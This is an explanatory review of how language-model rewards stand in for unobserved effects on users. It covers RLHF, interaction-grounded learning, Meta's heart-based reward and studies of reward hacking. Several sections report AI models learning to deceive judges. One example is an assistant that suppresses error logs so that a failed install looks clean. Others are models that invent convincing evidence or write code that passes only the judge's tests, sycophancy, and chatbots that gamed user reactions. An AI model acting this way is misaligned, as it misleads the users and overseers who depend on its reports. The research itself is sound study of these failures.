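# Learning reward signals for language model replies when their effects on users are unobserved

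## Why the effect of a reply is missing from its reward

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers first train such a model on a very large body of text and then adjust it to answer people usefully. In much of this second stage, the model writes a reply, some procedure gives the reply a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model so that replies with high rewards become more likely. When the reward comes from human judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

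People often consult an assistant because they want something to happen later. A student wants to pass a test, for example, or someone who has quarreled with a friend wants to keep the friendship. Developers want training to improve this later effect on the user, called the *target outcome*, but the reward almost never includes it. They rely instead on a *proxy signal*, something measurable that stands in for the target outcome, such as a rating.

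### From prompt to outcome

A reply reaches its outcome through several stages, and the provider's record normally gives out partway along.

| Stage | A student with a homework problem | What the provider normally has |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Asks how to solve the problem | The full text |
| Reply | Gets the answer, or a guiding question | The full text |
| Beliefs and mood | Feels sure or puzzled, rightly or wrongly | Only what the student types or clicks |
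| Action | Closes the book, or practises further | Nothing, unless it happens in the chat |
| Later outcome | Passes or fails the test | Nothing |

The companies describe the same limit in their own research. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) analyzed 131,484 conversations, filtered from about 4.5 million, in which people sought advice, coaching, counselling or company. Users' tone was slightly more positive in their last three messages than in their first three. The researchers note that this change is hard to interpret, because people tend to open with the problem and discuss it more neutrally later. They had only the text of single conversations and did not follow the same people over time, so they could not claim a lasting benefit. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined roughly 38,000 conversations in which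 people asked what they should do in their own lives. The transcripts did not show how those people then acted or whom they would have asked otherwise, and the researchers propose follow-up interviews to find out.

Some companies also record what users do after the conversation ends. According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company cares whether users leave having done what they came for, and it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. A return visit is ambiguous evidence of a reply's effect, because a student who learned nothing from the last answer has good reason to come back for another. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, draw a parallel with recommender systems, where platforms moved from clicks to long-term retention as a measure of value. This shift often failed to capture harms such as addiction,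 or made them worse.

### Why providers rarely record the rest

The most obvious obstacle is time. Training requires a reward for every reply the model learns from, and if that reward depends on a test six weeks later, it arrives six weeks late. Follow-up is also expensive, and most follow-up studies are small. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes an exception, a study in Estonia with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months, which the company hopes will eventually help it improve its models. As Denton and colleagues note, diaries and panel studies scale poorly, and their results generally arrive after developers have built the model, too late to shape its training.

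By a rough calculation, a developer would need about 90 students per reply to distinguish a 50% pass rate from a 70% pass rate (at 5% significance and 80% power), and nearly 10,000 per reply to distinguish 50% from 52%. Fitting one model to many prompts could reduce the number of students needed for each by pooling the evidence, but a rater can compare two replies on the spot.

Privacy is a further constraint. Someone has to keep a link between a conversation in March and an exam result in May, and users may least want such a link when the conversation is about illness or marriage. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue for training on long-term wellbeing in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They accept much of the objection that follow-up would be noisy, biased and an invitation to surveillance, and ask for minimal, opt-in measurement. But they respond that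 engagement and retention also shape people's lives in the long run, and that nobody audits this effect.

Even when the result of a reply is observed, the reply is only one of many influences on it. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee and Park, 2026) classified 14,637 replies to 203 students in a university course by how much help each one gave. The level of help added little to predictions of three later exam results that already accounted for prior achievement and how the students conducted the dialogue. More than 95% of the replies either explained or solved the problem, so there was little variation to study, and the finding is weaker evidence of no effect than it may seem. A developer would usually face the same difficulty in ordinary logs.

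The last obstacle would remain even with perfect records. A student receives one reply, and nobody can observe how the same student would have done after the other. If a random half of the students receive one reply and the rest receive the other, the difference in pass rates estimates the average effect, but not the effect on any single student. A *preference comparison*, a judgement that one of two replies to the same prompt is better, avoids this problem because the rater can see both replies, but the rater compares the texts and not their effects.

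### How comparisons become a reward

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard procedure. Developers collect many preference comparisons and use them to train a *reward model*, a model that gives any reply a numerical score r. They assume that scores and choices are related by the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

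If two replies have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. The reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Developers train it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula, which means minimising −log P(chosen reply preferred to rejected reply) across the comparisons. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for this step when training InstructGPT, whose methods it later used for ChatGPT.

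The reward model then trains the *policy*, which is the language model itself, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to replies. Left alone, the algorithm would chase high scores into strange text. Developers therefore subtract a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving the policy away from the model it started from. The policy maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability of a reply. The number β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty: a large β holds the policy near its starting point, a small β lets it go further for reward. The problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

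This calculation leaves out what happens to the user. Lambert contrasts the set-up with ordinary reinforcement learning, where an action changes the state of the world and the reward depends on that state. For example, a thermostat turns on the heater, the room warms, and the thermostat is rewarded if the room is near the right temperature. In standard RLHF, an episode consists of one prompt and one reply, and the next prompt comes from a fixed dataset regardless of the reply. A thermostat trained this way would be rewarded according to which of its decisions judges liked when they read them, without any measurement of the room's temperature.

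### A worked example

Suppose the student from before could receive either reply A, which gives the answer, or reply B, which asks a guiding question. Raters prefer A in 80% of comparisons, which the formula converts into r_A − r_B = ln 4, about 1.39. Later, 50% of students who received A pass the test, compared with 70% of those who received B. These figures are invented, and a real policy chooses among countless replies.

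The policy starts at even odds, so 60% of students pass. Training multiplies the odds of A by exp(ln 4 / β), which is 4^(1/β).

| Training | Odds of A to B | A chosen | Average reward (r_B set to 0) | Students who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.69 | 60% |
| β = 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 1.11 | 54% |
| β = 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 1.30 | 51.2% |
| β = 0.25 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% | 1.38 | 50.1% |

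The average reward rises at every step while the pass rate falls, so a developer who sees only the reward would conclude that training is going well. More comparisons would make the 80% figure more precise but would not change the policy. If the pass rates were used as the reward (0.5 for A, 0.7 for B) with β = 0.1, the odds would move to about 7.4 to 1 in favour of B, and 67.6% of students would pass.

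The example shows *reward misspecification*, in which the reward ranks some replies differently from the target outcome. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) defines it similarly, as a proxy reward's failure to preserve the preference ordering of the true, unobserved objective. By this definition, a proxy can be inaccurate without being misspecified. If raters had preferred B only 55% of the time, they would have understated its advantage, but training at β = 0.25 would still have raised the pass rate to 63.8%. The reward in the example is wrong from the first step of training. More often, according to the paper, the proxy tracks quality early in training and diverges from it under stronger optimisation. Training so hard on a proxy that the proxy rises while the target outcome falls is called *overoptimisation*.

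An experiment with real students gives modest support for the example's conflict between what students like and what teaches them. In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students in a robotics course to one of two tutors and analysed the 66 who attended the third lab session. One tutor answered with guiding questions, while the other made students improve their request and then answered it. Students considered the questioning tutor less efficient, yet in the third session those who used it improved more between the tests before and after the lab. However, the first two sessions showed no difference in learning, and the questioning group began the third with lower scores, so some of its gain may be catching up.

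In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), an online experiment, participants rated explanations as more effective than simply seeing the correct answer, although the explanations did not reliably improve their learning. But those who worked with a Socratic tutor, which teaches by asking questions, did better on the skills they had practised and also reported more interest and less frustration. Students who work through guiding questions may like them well enough. If so, raters who only read the two replies would misjudge the experience as well as the result. Figures like 50% and 70% for a later test are even harder to get. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field and found thin evidence on human learning gains, especially on whether learning lasts or transfers to new problems.

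### Credit assignment

Anderson and colleagues extend the argument from tests to wellbeing, by which they mean how a person's life goes over days, weeks or longer (less regret, progress towards goals, better relationships). They describe the difficulty as one of *credit assignment*, the reinforcement learning problem of working out which earlier actions contributed to a later result. Feedback becomes sparser and noisier as the horizon lengthens. Training by small numerical adjustments then tends to follow the more plentiful signal, which is approval in the moment. Anderson and colleagues expect this to lead to sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

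One example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply once. Repeated every few days for weeks, it can delay the user from looking honestly at the situation, yet judging replies one at a time would never penalise it. The student example cannot represent this kind of harm, because each reply in it does harm on its own.

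Credit assignment divides a result among the actions that led to it, but for most conversations no result is ever observed. One remedy Anderson and colleagues consider is a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out, which would supply a reward at every turn. They note that such techniques spread an objective over many steps but cannot supply the objective, so somebody must still decide what counts as a good outcome and collect examples of it. They regard comparing whole courses of conversation, with labels gathered over time, as the most expensive option. The cheapest is to score single replies for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective, but these features would first need checking against real outcomes. They report no training experiment, and they ask only that providers offer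 at least one opt-in mode optimised for long-term wellbeing, even if the ordinary default stays the same.

### What stands in for the outcome

Developers and researchers have meanwhile trained models on a range of substitutes, or proposed doing so:

- A judge's opinion of the reply, which can reveal only so much when the judge does not know the outcome.
- A button press by a real user, such as a heart or a thumbs-up.
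- A surrogate, an early measurement that serves statistically to predict the effect of a change on a later outcome.
- A simulated consequence, which the rater reads before giving a hindsight rating.
- The predicted mood of a simulated user, a language model that plays the user during training.
- The test result of a simulated student.
- A written standard, against which a grader checks the reply itself.

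## What can be learned when the judge does not see the outcome

A judge who compares two replies to a homework question has to guess what each one will do for the student. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when developers train on such guesses. In its model, an assistant passes through an *episode*, a sequence of situations called states. Each state has a true reward, and the episode's *return* is the sum of these rewards. The assistant has access to the states, but the judge gets only an observation of each one, such as a line in a log file, and different states can produce the same observation.

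The judge uses the log to form a belief, which assigns a probability to each episode that could have produced it. When comparing two logs, the judge works out the average return of each under that belief and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with these averages as the scores. Suppose a developer fits a reward model to these choices as though the judge had seen everything. If each state always produces the same observation, then with unlimited comparisons the reward model assigns each episode the return that the judge expects from its log. A policy trained on that reward maximises the average return that the judge believes its episodes had, rather than their actual average return.

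The student's case differs slightly because the test is in the future, so the judge's guess is a forecast. The mathematics is the same if the episode runs until the day of the test.

### Hiding a failure

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on graphics cards. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA loses 5. The assistant can also add a short instruction that discards error messages. The log still shows a successful CUDA installation, but after a failed one it looks exactly as if the assistant had stopped after the drivers. A hidden failure loses r points more than an open one because the user dislikes concealment.

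Suppose that CUDA installs half the time, that r is 1, and that a judge who finds no mention of CUDA assigns a 50% probability to a hidden failure.

| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True average return | Average return in the judge's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training selects the assistant that hides errors. The judge deducts 5 points for an open failure. For a log that shows no error, it deducts (5 + r) times the probability it assigns to a hidden failure, where r is the extra penalty for hiding. Hiding therefore scores better when that probability is below 5/(5 + r), which is 83% here, so a judge can think concealment more likely than not and still reward it. A larger r lowers the threshold (to 50% if r is 5), but a judge will apply the penalty only if it suspects something.

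A judge who strongly suspects hidden failures can also lead training to select the worse action. If CUDA would install only one time in ten, the assistant should stop after the drivers and take its 1 point. But a judge who is 90% sure that a log that doesn't mention CUDA hides a failure values stopping at −4.4. Attempting the installation with full logging averages −2.5, and the judge values it correctly because nothing is hidden. Training therefore selects the attempt, even though it will probably fail.

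### Paying to reveal information

The other example concerns installing NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. Ordinary logging records only errors, so a successful installation does not appear in the log. The assistant can switch on detailed logging, which confirms a success but produces a long log that the user would prefer not to read. Relative to having Python working without NumPy, a successful installation adds 5 points, a visible failure subtracts 1, and the long log subtracts 1 from a success. The installation again works half the time.

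| After installing Python, the assistant | True average return | In the eyes of a judge who gives a silent log a 10% chance of meaning success | In the eyes of a judge who gives it 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Installs NumPy quietly | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs NumPy with detailed logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

An assistant trained by a distrustful judge learns to install NumPy with a long log, while one trained by a trusting judge learns not to install it. No level of trust in between leads the assistant to install NumPy quietly, which is best for the user. This is because a silent log receives the same reward whether or not the assistant tried to install NumPy, and trying risks a visible failure.

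Lang and colleagues name two faults in these examples. They define both by comparing a policy with the truly best one, using the size of the judge's errors, measured separately for episodes the judge overrates and episodes it underrates.

- *Deceptive inflation*: the judge overrates the policy's episodes by more, on average, than those of the best policy, and the policy looks better than the best policy does.
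- *Overjustification*: the judge underrates the policy's episodes by less, but the policy's true return is lower.

Hiding the CUDA error is deceptive inflation. The detailed log is an example of overjustification, in which the assistant sacrifices too much to improve the judge's understanding. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student spending the whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

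A policy that looks best without being best must show at least one of these faults relative to a best policy that does not look best. This theorem assumes that each state always gives the same observation. The assistant need not intend either fault, since both are defined only by returns and the judge's errors. The theorem also applies to direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

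### Differences that comparisons cannot reveal

Part of the problem is that the developer treats the judge as fully informed. Suppose instead that the developer knows the judge's beliefs exactly and fits the reward accordingly. The developer can then learn from the comparisons the average return that the judge attaches to each log, up to a constant added to all the averages. The developer can learn nothing else from them, because changing the returns without changing these averages doesn't change any comparison.

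Lang and colleagues write the beliefs as a matrix B, with a row for each log and a column for each possible episode, and the returns as a list G, so the judge's averages are BG. They define the *ambiguity* as the set of changes G′ to the returns that leave these averages the same (BG′ = 0) and that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. They prove that comparisons determine the returns up to a change in this set and an additive constant.

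In the CUDA example, the reward remains ambiguous even if the developer models the judge perfectly, because a successful installation gives the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the judge considers the two cases equally likely, the developer could add 100 points to the reward for success with suppressed errors, subtract 100 from the reward for ordinary success, and fit every comparison equally well. A policy trained on that reward would hide errors.

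With NumPy, the ambiguity disappears. A silent log could come from a quiet success or from no attempt, but the developer can work out the value of making no attempt from other episodes that contain the same states and have unambiguous logs. The developer can then use that value and the average for the silent log to work out the value of a quiet success.

Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of fitting on four versions of these examples, using a simulated judge. Ordinary fitting never found the best policy, while fitting that accounted for the judge's beliefs found it in three versions. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the returns. If ambiguity remains, a reward that fits all the data can lead to a worse policy than ordinary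 fitting would.

The same difficulty can arise in tutoring. Suppose some chats end with the student writing that it all makes sense now, and raters think the student is equally likely to have understood the material or to be mistaken about understanding it. Their comparisons might imply that such an ending is worth 5 points. Real understanding could then be worth 10 points and mistaken confidence 0, or the reverse, and adding raters with the same beliefs would not help determine which. Some judgements would have to come from people who know how the student did, and hindsight ratings are meant to provide them.

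In practice, nobody has the matrix B. People differ in their beliefs, and nobody holds beliefs about every detail of a complex situation. A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), models which features a person uses to think about a situation and the degree to which they believe each is present. The ambiguity disappears if this model is complete, in a sense the paper defines. A complete model need not match the person exactly, as long as it covers the true model of their beliefs. The paper sketches how developers might build such a model from large pretrained models.

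Chat poses a further problem because the assistant writes much of what its judge reads. Lang and colleagues deliberately leave this problem out by assuming that observations depend on the state of the world and not directly on the assistant's actions. Their example of what this assumption excludes is an AI system that manages someone's savings and assures the owner that the savings are growing.

### Learning from reactions of unknown meaning

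Most users never compare replies. They type "hm" or "right" and carry on, and the system isn't told whether these words mean the reply was good. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) studied whether a system can learn from such reactions alone. In each round, the learner receives a context x (a request, say) and takes an action a from a fixed list. The environment then produces a reward r of 0 or 1 and some feedback y, but the learner observes only y. It has to learn both a good policy and a *decoder* that estimates the reward from the feedback.

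Xie and colleagues assume *conditional independence*, meaning that given the reward, the feedback depends on neither the context nor the action. For example, the owner of a smart speaker may express pleasure and annoyance in any way, as long as how they express each doesn't change with the request or the answer.

Maximising the decoded reward by itself would achieve nothing, because a decoder that always outputs 1 gets a perfect score. Xie and colleagues therefore maximise the policy's advantage over another policy that is known to be bad. Under conditional independence,

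decoded advantage = (V(policy) − V(bad policy)) × Δ

where V is the average true reward and Δ is the decoder's average output after a success minus its average output after a failure. The learner can estimate the product but neither factor. The product is large when the policy is good and the decoder reads the feedback correctly. It can also be large when the policy is terrible and the decoder has success and failure the wrong way round, since two negative numbers multiply to a positive one.

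In a simple hypothetical example of the problem, a tutor can either give the answer or ask a guiding question. Half of the students are beginners, and each student responds with one word.

| | Tutor gives the answer | Tutor asks a question |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | "right" | "okay" |
| Advanced student | "okay" | "right" |

Perhaps "right" means that the reply helped, in which case beginners need answers and advanced students need questions. Or perhaps students say "right" when they have given up, in which case beginners need questions and advanced students need answers. Both possibilities produce this table, so data from more students would not help us tell them apart. Comparison with a tutor who picks at random doesn't help either, because that tutor succeeds half the time in both cases. The correct reading gives an advantage of (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5, and the reversed reading gives (0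 − 0.5) × (−1) = 0.5.

To break the tie, Xie and colleagues assume that the bad policy fails often enough. If only one of the tutor's ten possible replies helped, random choice would succeed 10% of the time, so the correct reading would score 0.9 and the reversed one 0.1. In effect, the reaction that random choice rarely produces must mean success. With two actions, random choice never fails often enough, so the developer needs knowledge from elsewhere. Suppose only a fifth of the students are beginners, and the developer knows that giving everyone the answer usually fails. Only a fifth of the students respond "right" to that policy, so "right" must mean success.

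Xie and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, in a task built to satisfy the method's assumptions. The action was a guess at the digit, and the feedback was a picture of a handwritten 1 if the guess was correct or a 0 if it was wrong. After 60,000 examples, the learner classified 82% of digits correctly, compared with 86% for a learner that received the rewards directly.

### From fixed reactions to personal ones

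People's reactions often depend on what the system did as well as on whether it worked. If a system tries to guess the number someone has in mind and shows them a 7, their brain activity reflects both the 7 itself and whether the guess was right. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) therefore lets the feedback depend on the action, but still requires that it not depend on the context once the action and reward are fixed.

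For each action separately, the method looks for a prediction from the context and a decoding of the feedback that match in real rounds but not when feedback is shuffled between rounds. This divides the feedback into two groups, but the developer can't tell from the division alone which group means success. The developer must therefore know, for every action, a policy whose success rate with that action is clearly below or clearly above one half. In simulated brain scans of people imagining one of three numbers, the method identified 89% of the numbers at the lowest noise level and 64% at the highest. The 2021 method stayed at about a third, the rate expected by chance.

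Between 2023 and 2025, other researchers allowed users to react differently to the same success, but only in single exchanges. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) extended this to interactions of several steps, and conversations with language models were a main motivation. The hidden reward comes only at the end of the interaction. They assume that the feedback depends only on this reward, the context, which can include who the user is, and the state before the final action. Once these are known, the final action and the earlier steps have no further effect on the feedback.

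Here too the method relies on success being rare. While gathering data, the learner picks the final action at random and learns to infer from the feedback which action it took. In a synthetic test, one of five actions succeeded 90% of the time and the other four 10% each. The chance that the learner had picked the good action is 0.9/1.3, or 69%, after a success and 0.1/3.7, or 3%, after a failure. Feedback that makes one action this likely must therefore mean success. The inference works separately for each context, so the learner could handle the 30% of episodes in which the signals had the opposite meaning. It reached an average reward of about 0.7, out of a possible 0.729. On two-turn dialogues about booking restaurants and films, with wrong options written by a language model, it reached 0.95 out of 1.

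### Whether the assumptions suit chat

Zhang and colleagues argue that a thumbs-up is a reaction to how well the final output met the user's wishes, so two replies that succeed equally should get the same reaction. This is plausible for a restaurant booking, because the user can tell whether the table is for the right evening. In teaching or personal advice, it would mean that two replies that leave someone equally mistaken get the same reaction, even if one flatters and the other is blunt. But users react better to flattery, which is why a reward learned from their reactions favors sycophancy.

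If students say thanks more often for direct answers than for guiding questions, regardless of how much they have learned, training on those thanks would favour direct answers, as training on the raters' preferences did in the earlier example. The 2022 method can in principle handle feedback that depends on the action as well as the outcome, but it needs many examples of each action, and an assistant that writes free text rarely gives the same reply twice.

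A more basic obstacle is that the feedback comes before the outcome. Zhang and colleagues assume that some decoder can recover the reward from the feedback, given the context and the final state. If two students in the same situation type the same words after an explanation, and one later passes the test while the other fails, no decoder can distinguish the two cases. At best, the method could recover from a chat the user's satisfaction at that moment, which is another proxy signal.

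The method also requires most actions to fail, but a random choice among an assistant's plausible replies would usually give the user something acceptable. A developer could add bad replies to the options, but would then have to send them to real users. The method suits tasks like booking, where a wrong action is easy to find and does little damage.

### An experiment with human judges

Lang and colleagues derived deceptive inflation for an idealised judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for a similar effect with human judges. The researchers used tasks with known answers so they could measure how often a model was right and how often people thought it was.

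In the reading task, a model received a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (short fragments of text), chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test in a hidden set, 34 on average. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Wen and colleagues first trained them to imitate good examples and then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

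- for reading, a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments;
- also for reading, a general reward model trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the replies of two models;
- for programming, whether the program passed the two easiest tests.

The programming reward was chosen after a pilot study in which people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The reward's correlation with human verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63).

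Afterwards, 35 people recruited through the freelance platform Upwork judged the reading answers. They could consult the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. These time limits did not apply to the people whose opinions had trained the reward models. The judges did not know whether an output came from before or after the reinforcement learning, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

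| Reward used in training | Rise in outputs that judges accepted | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

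The models' accuracy hardly improved. With the specific reward model, judges who chose between two answers ended up doing worse than chance. The last column includes only questions that the models got wrong both before and after, so a change in difficulty cannot explain its results. The judges spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort cannot explain the programming result.

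The trained reading model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and made up more believable evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so judges had to rely on their own tests, and its faulty programs could pass all of them. In one case its program passed all the judge's tests but only 27% of the hidden ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the hidden tests but usually failed the first test a judge tried. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, accuracy did rise, and the wrong answers misled people far less often.

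### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. In the reading task, the code cut each story to 482 tokens during training, about a tenth of its usual length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough text to determine the answer. The reward models received no story at all. The policy could therefore rarely learn to answer correctly, but it could still learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy settled on one letter, A or B, for about 98% of its answers.

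They then gave the full story to both the policy and the general reward model, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% under the original conditions. When they restored the shortened stories but kept the newer model, accuracy remained close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain models in the other two settings. They found that training had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions in the programming task, and they suspect that a tight length limit encouraged the dense code.

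Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They point out that popular training software commonly shortens texts, and say they withheld the passage from the specific reward model on purpose because real judges have no time to check long documents. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentioned this and presented its set-up as standard practice.

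The human results still show that a reward computed without the relevant facts produced text that misled people who had access to those facts. The judges had the passage, but they accepted many more wrong answers about it after the policy was trained. The experiment is much weaker evidence about ordinary training, in which the policy can usually find the right answer. The replication gave the story to both the policy and the reward model, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from a better-informed judge.

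*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on preferences makes a model more sycophantic when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the high-reward replies that the starting model already produces. The same reasoning applies to persuasive errors, which suggests why the policy's information matters. A policy that can't read the story has few well-founded answers, so its highest-scoring replies are mostly made up but confidently stated. If it can read the story, many of its highest-scoring replies can be correct.

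*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that models used more misleading language after RLHF, this time on a marketplace benchmark and a political neutrality benchmark. The share of replies that evaluators gave the top rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. All four types of misleading language that the paper tracks became more common on both benchmarks. On the political questions, vague qualifiers rose by 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%, while unverified claims and true but misleading statements each rose by about 4%. These figures describe the text of the replies and do not measure how many readers came away with a false belief.

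## Heart reactions at Meta AI and the statistics of early signals

The judges in the experiments above were hired to give their opinions. Meta has instead tried counting the hearts that ordinary users of its Meta AI chatbot leave on replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company turned these hearts into a reward and tested the resulting models on the public.

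Han and colleagues favor feedback from users because annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, so a model trained on annotators' choices learns the researchers' idea of a good reply. They argue that the chatbot should serve its users, who have other goals and values. They call hearts practical proxies for user satisfaction and do not claim that hearts measure it.

A user knows things that an annotator can only guess, such as what they wanted and how the reply made them feel. But a user who presses the heart, like an annotator, judges the reply before its advice has had any consequences.

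### Choosing the heart

To leave a heart, a user presses and holds a reply and picks the emoji. About 0.1% of replies get one. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They write that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes" and that they check the choice afterwards.

Their long-term criterion was retention, meaning that a new user was still active between days 8 and 14 after first using the chatbot. They used logistic regression to relate the odds of returning (the probability of returning divided by the probability of not returning) to the user's reactions on the first day, controlling for several other factors, including how many prompts the user sent that day.

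A heart ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of returning, an odds ratio of 1.08. The odds ratio was 1.05 for thumbs up, the signal OpenAI used in ChatGPT, and 0.93 for thumbs down. If 40% of users normally return, an odds ratio of 1.08 raises that to 41.9%.

### From hearts to a reward model

Han and colleagues trained a small language model to estimate, from up to ten turns of a conversation, the probability that the latest reply would get a heart. They call this estimate P[Love]. They trained the model on a million replies, each labelled 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it did not, and raised the share of hearts in this dataset to 10% so that there would be enough of them to learn from.

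The label 0 is hard to interpret because 999 of every thousand replies have no heart, and these must include many that users found excellent. The replies also come from different conversations, so a classifier could learn which conversations attract hearts instead of which replies deserve them. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of preference comparisons, removed one reply from each pair and trained on the rest. Accuracy at picking the better of two replies fell by only 3%. This is reassuring about the method, but an annotator had judged every reply in the public data, whereas most users never react at all.

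On later conversations, P[Love] ranked a reply with a heart above one without 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart rate when real users tried them. Meta could therefore predict before release which version would collect more hearts. None of the ten had been trained to raise this score, so the correlation could not show how well the score would predict hearts for a model trained to maximize it. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict in this way.

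The researchers found two weaknesses before training began. P[Love] was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and they expected it to improve only tone or style. Its scores were also sometimes too low for valid refusals, because users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one. Removing such examples with a safety classifier helped only slightly. They left most of the data unchanged and relied on a separate safety reward to protect refusals.

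### The live test

The policy was a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. In each round it generated four replies to a prompt, and training made the one a reward model scored highest more likely, subject to a KL penalty. The three rewards were helpfulness as annotators judge it, safety, and P[Love], each with its own set of prompts. Han and colleagues fixed the weights of helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and trained three models with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on P[Love].

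| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from real users, relative to weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The first row comes from an A/B test in which the company randomly assigned users to the three models. Each model answered at least a million prompts. Hearts per million prompts rose from about 1,000 with the first model to 1,097 and 1,280 with the other two. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain is 0.7% to 18.7%, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one user may send many. The larger gain is much more certain, with an interval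 of 19% to 37%.

Han and colleagues report the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Those percentages mean little because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero, but differences between scores can be interpreted. A reply that scores 0.07 lower than another on the same prompt should win about 48% of comparisons, and one that scores 0.25 lower should win about 44%. By this rough measure, annotators would notice the loss of helpfulness at the larger weight but would still often prefer the replies produced with it.

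Safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point with either weight. Han and colleagues think some trade-off is unavoidable, because effort put into optimizing one reward leaves less for the others.

### Goodbyes

Training made the replies more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and barely changed their length. Among the most common uses, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. The model with the larger weight also became prone to ending conversations with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!". It replied to a user's gibberish with a goodbye, and did so again when the gibberish continued. In another example, a high-scoring reply to a greeting told the user that it had been nice chatting.

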